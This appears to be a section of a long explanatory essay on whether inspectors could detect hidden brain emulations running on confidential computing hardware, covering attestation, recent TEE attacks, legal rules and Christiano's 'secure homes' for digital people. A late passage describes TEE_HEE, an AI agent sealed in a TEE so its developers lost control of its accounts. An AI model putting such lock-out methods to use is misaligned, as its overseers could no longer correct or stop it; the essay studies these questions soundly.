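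Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but five years of serious effort would probably be enough. They think new devices outside the chips could be ready after several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to reach most machines. In June 2026 Gloria Z still listed tightly limiting unknown computing as one of the problems with no settled design.

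An inspector starting today would therefore depend mostly on access to the building. With a full count of the equipment, cameras on the exits, a meter on every server and attestation from every chip that supports it, they would have a reasonable chance of noticing 1,000 accelerators doing undeclared work, but could not guarantee that they would notice a single one.

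## Deciding whether to trust the chip that signs

So far the inspector has assumed that a valid signature comes from a trustworthy chip. Every certificate chain ends at a root of trust, which is the chip maker's master key together with the maker's assurance that its chips measure software correctly and keep their keys secret. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, a customer has to trust that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, kept its root keys safe, issued only genuine certificates and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. The inspector can't check any of this from a report.

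### If the maker lies, obeys an order or loses a key

A dishonest maker could certify a key that belongs to no chip. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. The host of the example site could then answer the inspector's requests from a laptop, using the measurement of an approved weather model, while the real servers ran an emulation. A maker could also build chips that sign false measurements. If they did this only for certain programs, the inspector's visit with a test program and a cable would not reveal it.

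Even an honest maker may have to obey its government. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, and if the US government wanted to hide a workload at an American site, it might order one of them to certify a false key and keep quiet. An inspector from another country could not rule this out, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about a site full of Chinese chips. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers from one country is probably unacceptable for treaties. The problem already affects policy outside treaties. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes confidential computing as a key technology for Europe's plans for "sovereign" clouds, which would still depend on hardware makers.

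If a thief copied a maker's root key, the maker would have to publish a new root and issue new certificates for every genuine chip. Until it did, no chip's report would prove anything. Stealing the secret from a single chip does less damage, but that secret is harder to replace because the maker burned it into the chip's fuses.

AMD's design limits what a thief can do with keys from outdated firmware. In simplified form, the chip starts from its root secret and hashes it repeatedly:

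*K*(*v*) = the root secret hashed 255 − *v* times

Here *v* is the firmware's version number. Someone who breaks into version 20 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 19, but cannot reverse the hash to get the value for version 21. Old firmware therefore cannot impersonate its replacement. But anyone with the root secret can calculate the value for every version.

The inspector's check on firmware versions relies on this chain. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips using only the host's software, so they could forge reports for any version. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the finding depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. An inspector would still have to stop accepting reports from that generation, even if AMD's reply may satisfy its customers, because an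 update cannot undo the leak.

### What a tenant fears and what an inspector fears

A threat model states which attackers a design is meant to resist. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI distinguishes four kinds in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The last column of the table applies them to an inspection.

| Attacker | In the makers' guarantees | In an inspection |
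|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Covered, with some exceptions | A minor concern |
| The host's administrator | Covered, with some exceptions | May work for the suspect |
| Someone with physical access to the server | Mostly excluded | May be the suspect |
| The chip maker, its suppliers or a state that can coerce them | Excluded | May be helping the suspect |

The exceptions in the first two rows include many side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing and patterns of memory use. The third row also has an exception. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, says TDX aims to protect against "simple" physical attacks such as memory probing, but *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that both Intel and AMD exclude active tampering with the connection between processor and memory.

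These exclusions make commercial sense. A hospital that rents servers mainly worries about intruders and dishonest employees, and *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud company would risk its reputation by tampering with its own machines. When researchers reported an attack on TDX in October 2025, Flashbots, a company that uses TEEs to process cryptocurrency transactions, concluded in its *T-time attack analysis* that its products were not directly affected. One reason was that it trusts its cloud hosts not to tamper with the hypervisor.

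An inspector cannot assume that a suspect host will leave the chip alone. A host that owns the machine can open it, keep it for years and practise on identical ones bought elsewhere. The tenant may also want to deceive the inspector. An ordinary tenant wants the chip's report to be true because it protects the tenant's own data, but a tenant running a prohibited mind would want the host's help in faking it.

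Attestation is much stronger when the tenant is dishonest but the host is honest, because a tenant who rents machines remotely cannot open them or replace the hypervisor. It is weakest when one company is both host and tenant.

ANSSI still recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence, but it concludes that the technology is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It notes that researchers have regularly bypassed the protections over the past ten years. It also found no certification standard that covers this kind of remote execution. It advises tenants who suspect their cloud company to move to one they trust, or to use their own hardware in a building they control. An inspector can't follow that advice, because the suspect's machines are the ones that need inspecting.

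### The security findings of 2025 and 2026

ANSSI published its paper on 1 October 2025, and researchers have announced many more findings since then. Some needed physical access to the server:

- WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, broke Intel's SGX on older servers, and Keysight (2025) warns that a signing key leaked in this way undermines attestation well beyond the machine it came from.
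- TEE.fail, published that October, exposed keys on newer Intel and AMD servers and, as SecurityWeek reported, undermined Nvidia's confidential mode too; Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) puts such attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the same reason.
- AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a finding that might have let an attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor, which AMD fixed from December 2025 even though it lay outside the guarantee.
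- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, needed control of the host and one brief visit to the server to break the protection of Intel and AMD machines and forge Intel's attestation, and they told both companies before publishing in September.

Others needed only control of the host's software:

- Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* covers, let a malicious host read AMD's confidential machines and forge their reports, and Shen and Qin write that AMD has issued updates.
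- *Mior* (2026) achieved the same two results against AMD in September.
- *SKYFALL* recovered secrets from AMD's confidential machines, and AMD assigned the flaw a number in the public register of vulnerabilities.
- Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) answers a report that a malicious host could infer a tenant's data on Intel servers by saying that tenants can prevent this in their own software.
- AMD's *SNPeek* classes a similar finding about AMD servers as known and out of scope, though AMD's latest chips add some protection.

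The physical attacks are inexpensive. *Proof of Cloud* puts the equipment for TEE.fail at under $1,000, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list $159 of parts for DDRop. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. Requiring the newest firmware would therefore not have protected an inspector from it.

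### A broken chip helps both sides

A fault that defeats a chip's secrecy could let an inspector read the tenant's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access by law enforcement among the ways someone might reach a server. With a warrant and a suitable fault, an inspector might find the table of neurons that the hardware was hiding.

But the host has had the same machine for longer. If the fault also exposes signing keys or lets someone change a measurement, the host could have used it to fake every report the inspector received. The host may have found the fault before any researcher published it, so after a discovery in September, the inspector may no longer be able to rely on a report filed in March.

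Keysight explains that a verifier cannot tell whether a stolen key signed a report. *TEE Anchor* notes that the maker's certificate ties each key to one chip, so an inspector with their own list of chip identities can reject keys stolen from chips not on the list. But a suspect host has physical access to every chip on the list and may be able to steal those keys.

Data read through a fault in the chip may be hard to use in court. If the fault lets someone write to the protected memory as well as read it, the defendant could argue that the inspector planted the emulation. An inspectorate might also want to keep a fault secret so it can keep reading workloads, but it could not then honestly accept reports from the same model of chip as proof of innocence.

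### What an inspector can do about it

The easiest remedy is to require current firmware. In August, Intel (2026) released updates for TDX module flaws it rated high-severity, and an inspector could raise the minimum accepted version the same day. Some updates also give the inspector something new to check. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a start-up test for one kind of memory tampering. Current AMD firmware runs this test and records its completion in the attestation report.

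If a chip's key leaks, the maker can revoke that key. *TEE Anchor* warns that the maker may take time to do so after someone reports a problem, so the inspector should keep a separate list of rejected chips. Neither measure repairs faults in the hardware. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes to the recent physical attacks. Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because the protection made it slower.

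**Tamper-evident enclosures.** A sealed cage shows whether anyone has opened it. It works even against physical attacks that nobody has discovered yet, and the inspector does not have to trust the chip maker. The seal must stay intact the whole time, though, because someone can install De Meulemeester and colleagues' device in minutes. The inspector must also check each machine before sealing it, in case someone tampered with it during delivery.

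The example site has 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. If each server had to be opened for repair once every two years, the inspector would have to attend nearly two repairs a day. A cage also doesn't protect against software attacks by the host, so it has to be combined with current firmware.

*TEE Anchor* and a similar Intel scheme use certificates to show who owns a machine. An inspector could combine these certificates with seals, signing them in place of the suspect host and only for machines in sealed cages. If a seal broke, the inspector would withdraw the certificate for the machine it protected. In *TEE Anchor*'s tests on Intel servers, checking such a certificate added about five milliseconds to an attestation.

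**Chips the inspector buys and installs.** If the inspector bought chips at random from ordinary dealers, the host could not tamper with them beforehand, and the maker would not know which ones to sabotage. Harack and colleagues propose building special-purpose verification devices and installing them in data centres, which would require far fewer trusted chips than replacing every accelerator. The devices would still need seals because they would sit in the host's building. Random buying would not protect against a maker that put the same backdoor in every chip.

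*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes adding verification mechanisms to the accelerators, so that several countries could check compliance without seeing private data. These mechanisms could observe the computing directly, but machines already in use would not have them.

**Signatures from several makers.** Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across keys from several makers. If three makers each had an independent 10% chance of helping a host lie, the chance that all three would help would be 0.1%. Makers under the same government are not independent, so at least one should come from a country with no reason to protect the host.

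Each maker's chip must also measure the same software independently. At present, the signatures of an accelerator and a main processor cover different things. TEE.fail exposed the weakness of this arrangement by showing that stolen attestation keys could also help an attacker defeat Nvidia's protection. Adding separate security chips to the server would provide more independent signatures, but *TEE Anchor* points out that such chips have had serious vulnerabilities too.

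**Open hardware.** Gloria Z considers the lack of auditable hardware the biggest problem and sees promise in published chip designs. OpenTitan, which began at Google, is an open design for a small security chip that holds keys and checks software as a machine starts. Some Chromebooks already use it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a similar component meant to be built into data-centre processors. Tropic Square is developing another open security chip.

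Experts from rival countries could all examine a published chip design for backdoors. But the factory might have changed the design, and reviewers cannot check a finished chip bit for bit, as they can a program by rebuilding it. Even a sound security component does not protect the rest of the processor, where many of the recent faults were.

Open designs do not settle who creates the keys either. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips. The maker would not have to choose the key at the factory and could not keep a copy. Someone would still have to record which public key belonged to which chip, but the inspector could do that in person.

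### Can the faults be fixed?

Gloria Z calls the security problems "numerous and fixable" and does not think their number shows that the approach is wrong. All complex systems have bugs, and secret designs slow down the people looking for them. Outside reviews support this view. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of TDX done for Google in cooperation with Intel. According to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*, the reviewers used AI tools and manual review and found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities.

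Optimists also expect commercial demand to pay for improvements. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* cites Apple's cloud service, the messaging app Signal and the 40% of Ethereum blocks built inside TEEs. If AI makes faults easier to find, makers could clear the backlog faster, although their opponents would have the same tools.

Some sceptics reject the technology altogether. One, replying to Gloria Z on the forum LessWrong, had watched companies use TEEs for decades to enforce copy protection and defend their business models against their own users, and concluded that "nothing good can be built on this foundation". This objection is partly about who controls the chips, so better security would not answer it. The security expert Schneier is less hostile. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, he calls enclaves critical to cloud computing but treats their vulnerabilities as unsurprising.

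The optimists have the better case on software faults, which chipmakers accept as their responsibility and usually fix. But Intel and AMD have mostly declined to defend against someone who can open the server, and their customers seem content with that, so the sceptics have the better case on physical attacks. Gloria Z, though optimistic, concedes that a company gains little by making its service robust against extreme adversaries. Governments that wanted chips that produce reliable evidence even when the server's owner tampers with them would therefore probably have to pay for the work themselves.

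## Choosing a rule for workloads that cannot be checked

Some workloads at the example site will never come with evidence that an inspector could accept. Older accelerators have no signing key, tenants can refuse to request a report, and a suspect host may have tampered with the chip that signs the report. An FHE workload may combine a hidden program with a destroyed key. Lawmakers could ban unreadable computing above a certain size, allow it only with attestation, allow it freely, or order key holders to decrypt.

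### What each rule would cost and miss

A size limit would be fairly easy to enforce on rented machines, because the host already knows how many accelerators each tenant uses. A limit of 1,000 accelerators, enough to run one spiking-level emulation in real time, would work well against FHE, because a tenant just under the limit would need about 14 months to run one hour of experience. It would work badly against TEEs, which run at nearly full speed. A tenant using TEEs on only 100 accelerators could, with enough memory, give one emulated person about 36 days of experience a year. If a mind needs only 10^15 operations a second, the limit would have to be below one accelerator.

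The limit would burden AI companies most, because their secret workloads are the largest. They would have to leave valuable or dangerous model weights readable to anyone who broke into the host's systems. Many hospitals and banks might stay under the limit.

Lawmakers could instead leave encryption alone and punish key holders who disobey a court order to decrypt. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 contains a power of this kind, with a maximum of two years in prison for most refusals. Decryption would expose the data of the people under investigation and of anyone whose records they hold, such as a hospital's patients. ITPro Today's *three homomorphic encryption trends for 2025* suggests that regulators could use FHE to run compliance checks without reading the data. This would reduce the exposure, but no one has a check that recognises a prohibited mind.

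An order to decrypt achieves nothing if the tenant has destroyed the key. A tenant who has encrypted two emulations together can hand over only the key to the contented one and keep the other hidden. And someone who faces a long sentence for torturing an emulation would probably accept two years in prison for refusing to decrypt.

If the law allowed unreadable computing only with attestation, tenants would have to pay for reviews of their software and replace hardware that cannot attest. A prohibited mind could still get through as unmeasured input to an approved program, or on a chip that the host had tampered with. FHE fits this rule poorly because a server can attest which program it ran on the ciphertext but not whether the ciphertext describes a person. The tenant would need to produce that evidence before sending the data, for example by having a TEE check the readable data and then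 encrypt it.

Allowing every workload that cannot be checked would place no burden on innocent tenants, but inspectors would be unable to protect any victims. The police could still follow payments, question informants and investigate stolen brain scans.

People who wanted to avoid a rule could use their own server or send the work abroad.

| Rule | What the owner of a private server might do | What an offshore host might do |
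|---|---|---|
| Ban above a size | Understate the size, or run the work unencrypted behind a locked door | Take the customers whose work is now illegal at home |
| Order to decrypt | Claim to have lost the key | Ignore the order, or truthfully reply that only the tenant has the key |
| Attestation required | Tamper with the chip, with years to practise | Attest to keep foreign customers, or refuse and serve others |
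| No restriction | Carry on as before | Compete on price alone |

The owner of a private server does not need encryption to hide an emulation from the public, because nobody else can log in. The inspector would need grounds for a warrant whichever rule applied. Offshore hosts are a bigger problem with FHE than with TEEs, because a tenant can send ciphertext to a host they do not trust at all. A government could forbid its residents to send brain data to hosts that do not attest. Customs officers or network operators might notice 8,000 terabytes leaving the country, but probably not the few hundred gigabytes that fit on one accelerator.

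Under any of these rules, a refusal to cooperate is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose one unreadable workload in 10,000 contained a prohibited mind, every guilty tenant refused to cooperate, and 5% of innocent tenants also refused, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Only about one refusal in 500 would come from a guilty tenant. A refusal might therefore justify a visit or a separate electricity meter, but not a conviction. Automatic shutdown as a penalty would be dangerous because losing the memory key could destroy the only copy of the person the inspector was trying to protect.

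### Secure homes for digital people

The main argument against a ban is that digital people may need encryption for their own safety. Anyone who steals a readable emulation can run as many copies as they like, in any conditions they choose. In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a defence in which a digital person lives in a virtual home and controls every detail of it. The person chooses whether to hear messages from outside and in what form. They can visit worlds that other people run, retreat home at any time, and pause themselves for as long as they want.

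The person then obfuscates their own program and the home together, distributes the result, and tries to destroy every unprotected copy. A thief could still run the obfuscated program, but only under the conditions built into the home.

Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it gives the same outputs but hides how it works. Ideally, someone with the scrambled version would learn nothing except its outputs for the inputs they tried. Vitalik recalls a 2001 proof that no method can achieve this for every program, because someone who has the code can always do more than someone who sees only its outputs, such as give the program its own code as input.

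Cryptographers therefore pursued a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It applies to two programs of the same size that always give the same outputs, such as one that calculates (*x* + 1)² and another *x*² + 2*x* + 1. If someone obfuscates one of them, nobody should be able to work out which one in any practical amount of time. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts, that an efficient iO method still hides as much as the best possible obfuscation.

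The difference from FHE lies in what the host can read and who has the key.

| | FHE | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Readable, unless the tenant hides it separately | Hidden |
| Inputs and outputs | Encrypted | Readable |
| Secret key | Held by someone outside the server | Hidden inside the program |

An emulation under FHE can talk to the outside world only through a key holder, who can also read its thoughts. An obfuscated emulation needs no key holder, because the program decrypts its own state and releases only what the emulated person chooses to say.

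iO applies to circuits, which perform one fixed calculation and stop, whereas a person has to keep running. Christiano solves this with an obfuscated controller that contains a secret key. At each step, the host gives it the person's encrypted state and any new input:

1. The controller checks that the state carries its own signature.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It calculates the next state and any reply.
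4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it with the reply.

The host stores the state between steps but cannot edit it, because an altered state would fail the signature check. The host can still run several copies, go back to an old state, or stop the person altogether.

### The cost of obfuscating a person

Christiano estimated that obfuscation slows computation by a factor of around 10^10. At that rate, the example site would take about 32 years to give one person one second of experience at the spiking level.

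Christiano hoped to avoid most of this overhead by obfuscating only a small controller. The brain simulation would run under FHE, which Christiano guessed might eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing, and the controller would check and decrypt the results. A method designed for brains might be faster, since it could reveal that the server was simulating a brain and hide only the brain's state. Christiano would not have been surprised by a total slowdown of only 2-fold, but also thought 10-fold or 10,000-fold quite plausible. The example site could run five secure homes in real time with a 2-fold slowdown, but only one home, at a thousandth of normal speed, with a 10,000-fold slowdown. The home itself would add little to the computing load, even with terabytes of memory.

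Existing obfuscation schemes are far from achieving this. The Ethereum Foundation's *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016) quotes an estimate of 130 million years to run an obfuscated circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. Researchers have since learned to build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) on well-studied assumptions, but Vitalik Buterin puts the running time of these schemes above λ^10, where λ measures security. λ is usually 100 or 120, so the running time is above 10^20 even at the lower value.

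A newer design called Diamond iO is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026) describes the improvement as a move from "galactic" to "planetary" running times, which are still infeasible. PSE, a privacy research group at the Ethereum Foundation, aims in its 2026 roadmap for a first obfuscated program that accepts at least 64 bits of input, about eight typed characters. Obfuscation will therefore probably not protect or hide an emulation for years to come.

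### Rewinding and the right to a single timeline

Even perfect obfuscation would not stop a captor from copying the program. The captor could save the person's state, send a message, then restore the saved state and try a different message, and the person would not remember the failed attempt. Christiano imagines a billion attempts. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of talking the person into revealing their source code, a million attempts would have a 63% chance of success, and ten million would almost certainly succeed.

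Christiano therefore wants digital people to have a right to a single timeline, meaning that nobody can duplicate or rewind them without their permission. The simplest way to enforce this right is with a small tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and a counter. The device signs each new input together with the counter's value, then adds one to the counter. The controller moves forward only if the signature is valid and the signed value matches the step it has reached.

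For example, suppose the captor says "hello" at step 500. To go back and say "goodbye" instead, the captor would need a signature on "goodbye" and 500, but the device has already moved on to 501. The person can still choose to create a second copy by assigning it its own device. The captor can also replay the original conversation exactly, because they already have those signatures. The device also has to withstand a captor who may own it, which current TEEs do not do reliably.

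Another version uses devices that each hold two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. The controller names 100 devices for its next step. To continue, the host must supply an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after that. The controller hashes all this into 100 bits, and each bit decides which secret one of the current devices must reveal. A different input would give different bits, so at least one device would have to reveal its other secret as well. These devices might be easier to build, but a person who received one new input a second would use up 8.64 million a day.

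Christiano's last remedy replaces the trusted device with a quantum computer that the person does not have to trust. It uses functions for which two inputs give the same output. The quantum computer can hold both inputs in a superposition, a combined quantum state, but measuring it reveals only one, and finding both is extremely hard. Before each step, the controller makes the quantum computer change this secret irreversibly and prove that it has done so, which prevents a captor from returning to the earlier secret.

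Christiano gave this idea at least an 85% chance of working but said it needed more analysis. It would fail if the captor had a quantum computer large enough to run the entire home in superposition. It also could not protect a copy that somebody stole before the person set up the secret. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* concerns a related tool, a quantum key that can sign only one message. Such a key could limit the person to one input per step.

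The quantum remedy also needs obfuscation that quantum computers cannot break. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call the existence of such obfuscation the main open question in the field. All current lattice-based candidates rest on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

A reader of Christiano's post proposed using a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The person would post a hash of their state and refuse to continue until others had added many more entries. A captor would need a lot of computing power to fake that record. The method could limit how many different versions of the person were running, but exact copies would all post the same hash, so the person could not count them.

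### What a captor could still do

Christiano presented secure homes as a fun cryptography problem and expected most digital people to rely on trust or on controlling their own hardware. Readers pointed out several dangers that would remain even if the cryptography worked.

Someone objected that a captive who retreated into their home would be in solitary confinement. Christiano replied that two free people could each stay in their own home, hold a call that felt like sitting in the same room, and check each other's identity with private keys. A captive could not talk to friends, but could pause or find something else to do at home. These options protect against torture, but a person who pauses has no assurance that anyone will ever rescue them.

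The same reader was more worried about deletion, which no encryption can prevent. The single timeline makes this worse, because a backup would not run on new inputs. To restore someone from last year's backup, a rescuer would need every signed input the person had received since, and a hostile host would probably not supply them. Another reader answered that the scheme would remove most of the reason to capture anyone, since the captor could no longer force the person to work. The first reader agreed that this would discourage people who wanted slave labour, but said it would not stop someone who wanted the person dead.

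The first reader suggested that an outside agency could check that hosts were still running the people in their care and keeping up-to-date copies of them. An inspector could do part of this with a memory challenge, which would show that the host still held the encrypted state without revealing its contents.

A third objection was that a captor could train an AI model on the person's conversations. The captor could then try a billion messages on the model and send only the most promising one to the real person, which would get round the ban on rewinding. The reader who raised this objection suggested using software to rephrase everything the person said and remove traces of their personality, but thought this might make lasting friendships difficult. The captor would need fewer conversations as AI models get better at imitating people.

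### An AI agent that its makers could not control

According to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, developers launched TEE_HEE, an AI agent with its own Twitter (now X) account, on 29 October 2024. They had sealed it inside an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the Nous team and developers from Teleport and Flashbots gave up control of the account.

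The developers first gave the software in the TEE the passwords to an email account and the Twitter account. The software replaced both with passwords it generated, then removed every phone number, connected app and open session that the developers could have used to get back in. It also created the private key for a cryptocurrency wallet. The chip then signed a report containing the account's name and the measurement of the virtual machine. The code was public, so anyone could rebuild it and compare the result with that measurement. The virtual machine had no administrator login, and the agent posted every 30 minutes.

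The developers kept some power over the agent. They could switch off the machine, and after seven days the software released the passwords to them. More importantly, the language model that wrote the posts ran outside the TEE, on a service called OpenRouter. Nous Research acknowledges that the agent relied on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. A dishonest operator of that service could have changed what the agent wrote without touching the sealed machine.

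TEE_HEE is therefore only a small precedent for a secure home. It shows that developers can lock themselves out of a program's accounts and prove it to strangers. But a captor could use the same method to seal a victim inside a machine and make rescue impossible.

### Could attestation prove that an occupant is free to leave?

From outside, an inspector could not distinguish a secure home from a prison that a captor had designed and then encrypted. Attestation might help if reviewers approved a standard home program in advance and the chip confirmed that the tenant was running it. Such a program would have to do the following:

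- create the occupant's private key inside the TEE, so that neither the host nor the tenant could sign for them;
- carry the inspector's questions to the occupant through an encrypted channel, without changing them;
- send back an encrypted answer of the same length at the same time each day, so that a captor could not tell whether the occupant had asked for help;
- stop the emulation, or move it to another attested machine, whenever the occupant chose.

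The inspector would learn only the answer, and the occupant's thoughts would stay private. Some of these parts exist. Meta's private AI service creates keys inside a TEE and ends encrypted connections there. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes a program in an Intel SGX enclave that could post one tweet from each volunteer's Twitter account and do nothing else with it. The volunteers saw a notice before they agreed and could withdraw consent at any time in their account settings. Unlike these volunteers, a digital person would have to refuse from inside a program that somebody else might have designed. Nobody has built a home program like this or tested one with an occupant, so the rest is conjecture.

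The hardest part would be establishing that the consent was real. A captor could edit the brain data before loading it to make the person agree to everything. The captor could also start many copies and show the inspector only one that said yes. The home would therefore need protection against rewinding, and the inspector would need evidence of where the brain data came from and who had handled it.

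The occupant would also need somewhere else to run. At $4 an hour for each accelerator, running one person in real time at the spiking level would cost about $35 million a year. A public refuge might have to keep people paused, or run them slowly, until it could afford more accelerators.

If these problems could be solved, the best of the four rules would be to allow unreadable computing only with attestation, because it could protect an occupant from both a captor and a prying inspector. A ban would take away the occupant's defence. An order to decrypt would be little better if the occupant held the key, because it would force them to let the state read their mind.

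Until someone comes close to emulating a human brain, there is little reason to restrict private computing on this ground. After that, lawmakers could require attestation for large rented workloads and reserve orders to decrypt for cases with specific evidence of a crime. If a tenant refused to attest, the inspector could order the host to keep the machine running and monitor it while a court decided what to do. An offshore host could ignore these rules, so governments would also have to guard brain scans closely, because a host needs a person's scan to run a copy of them.
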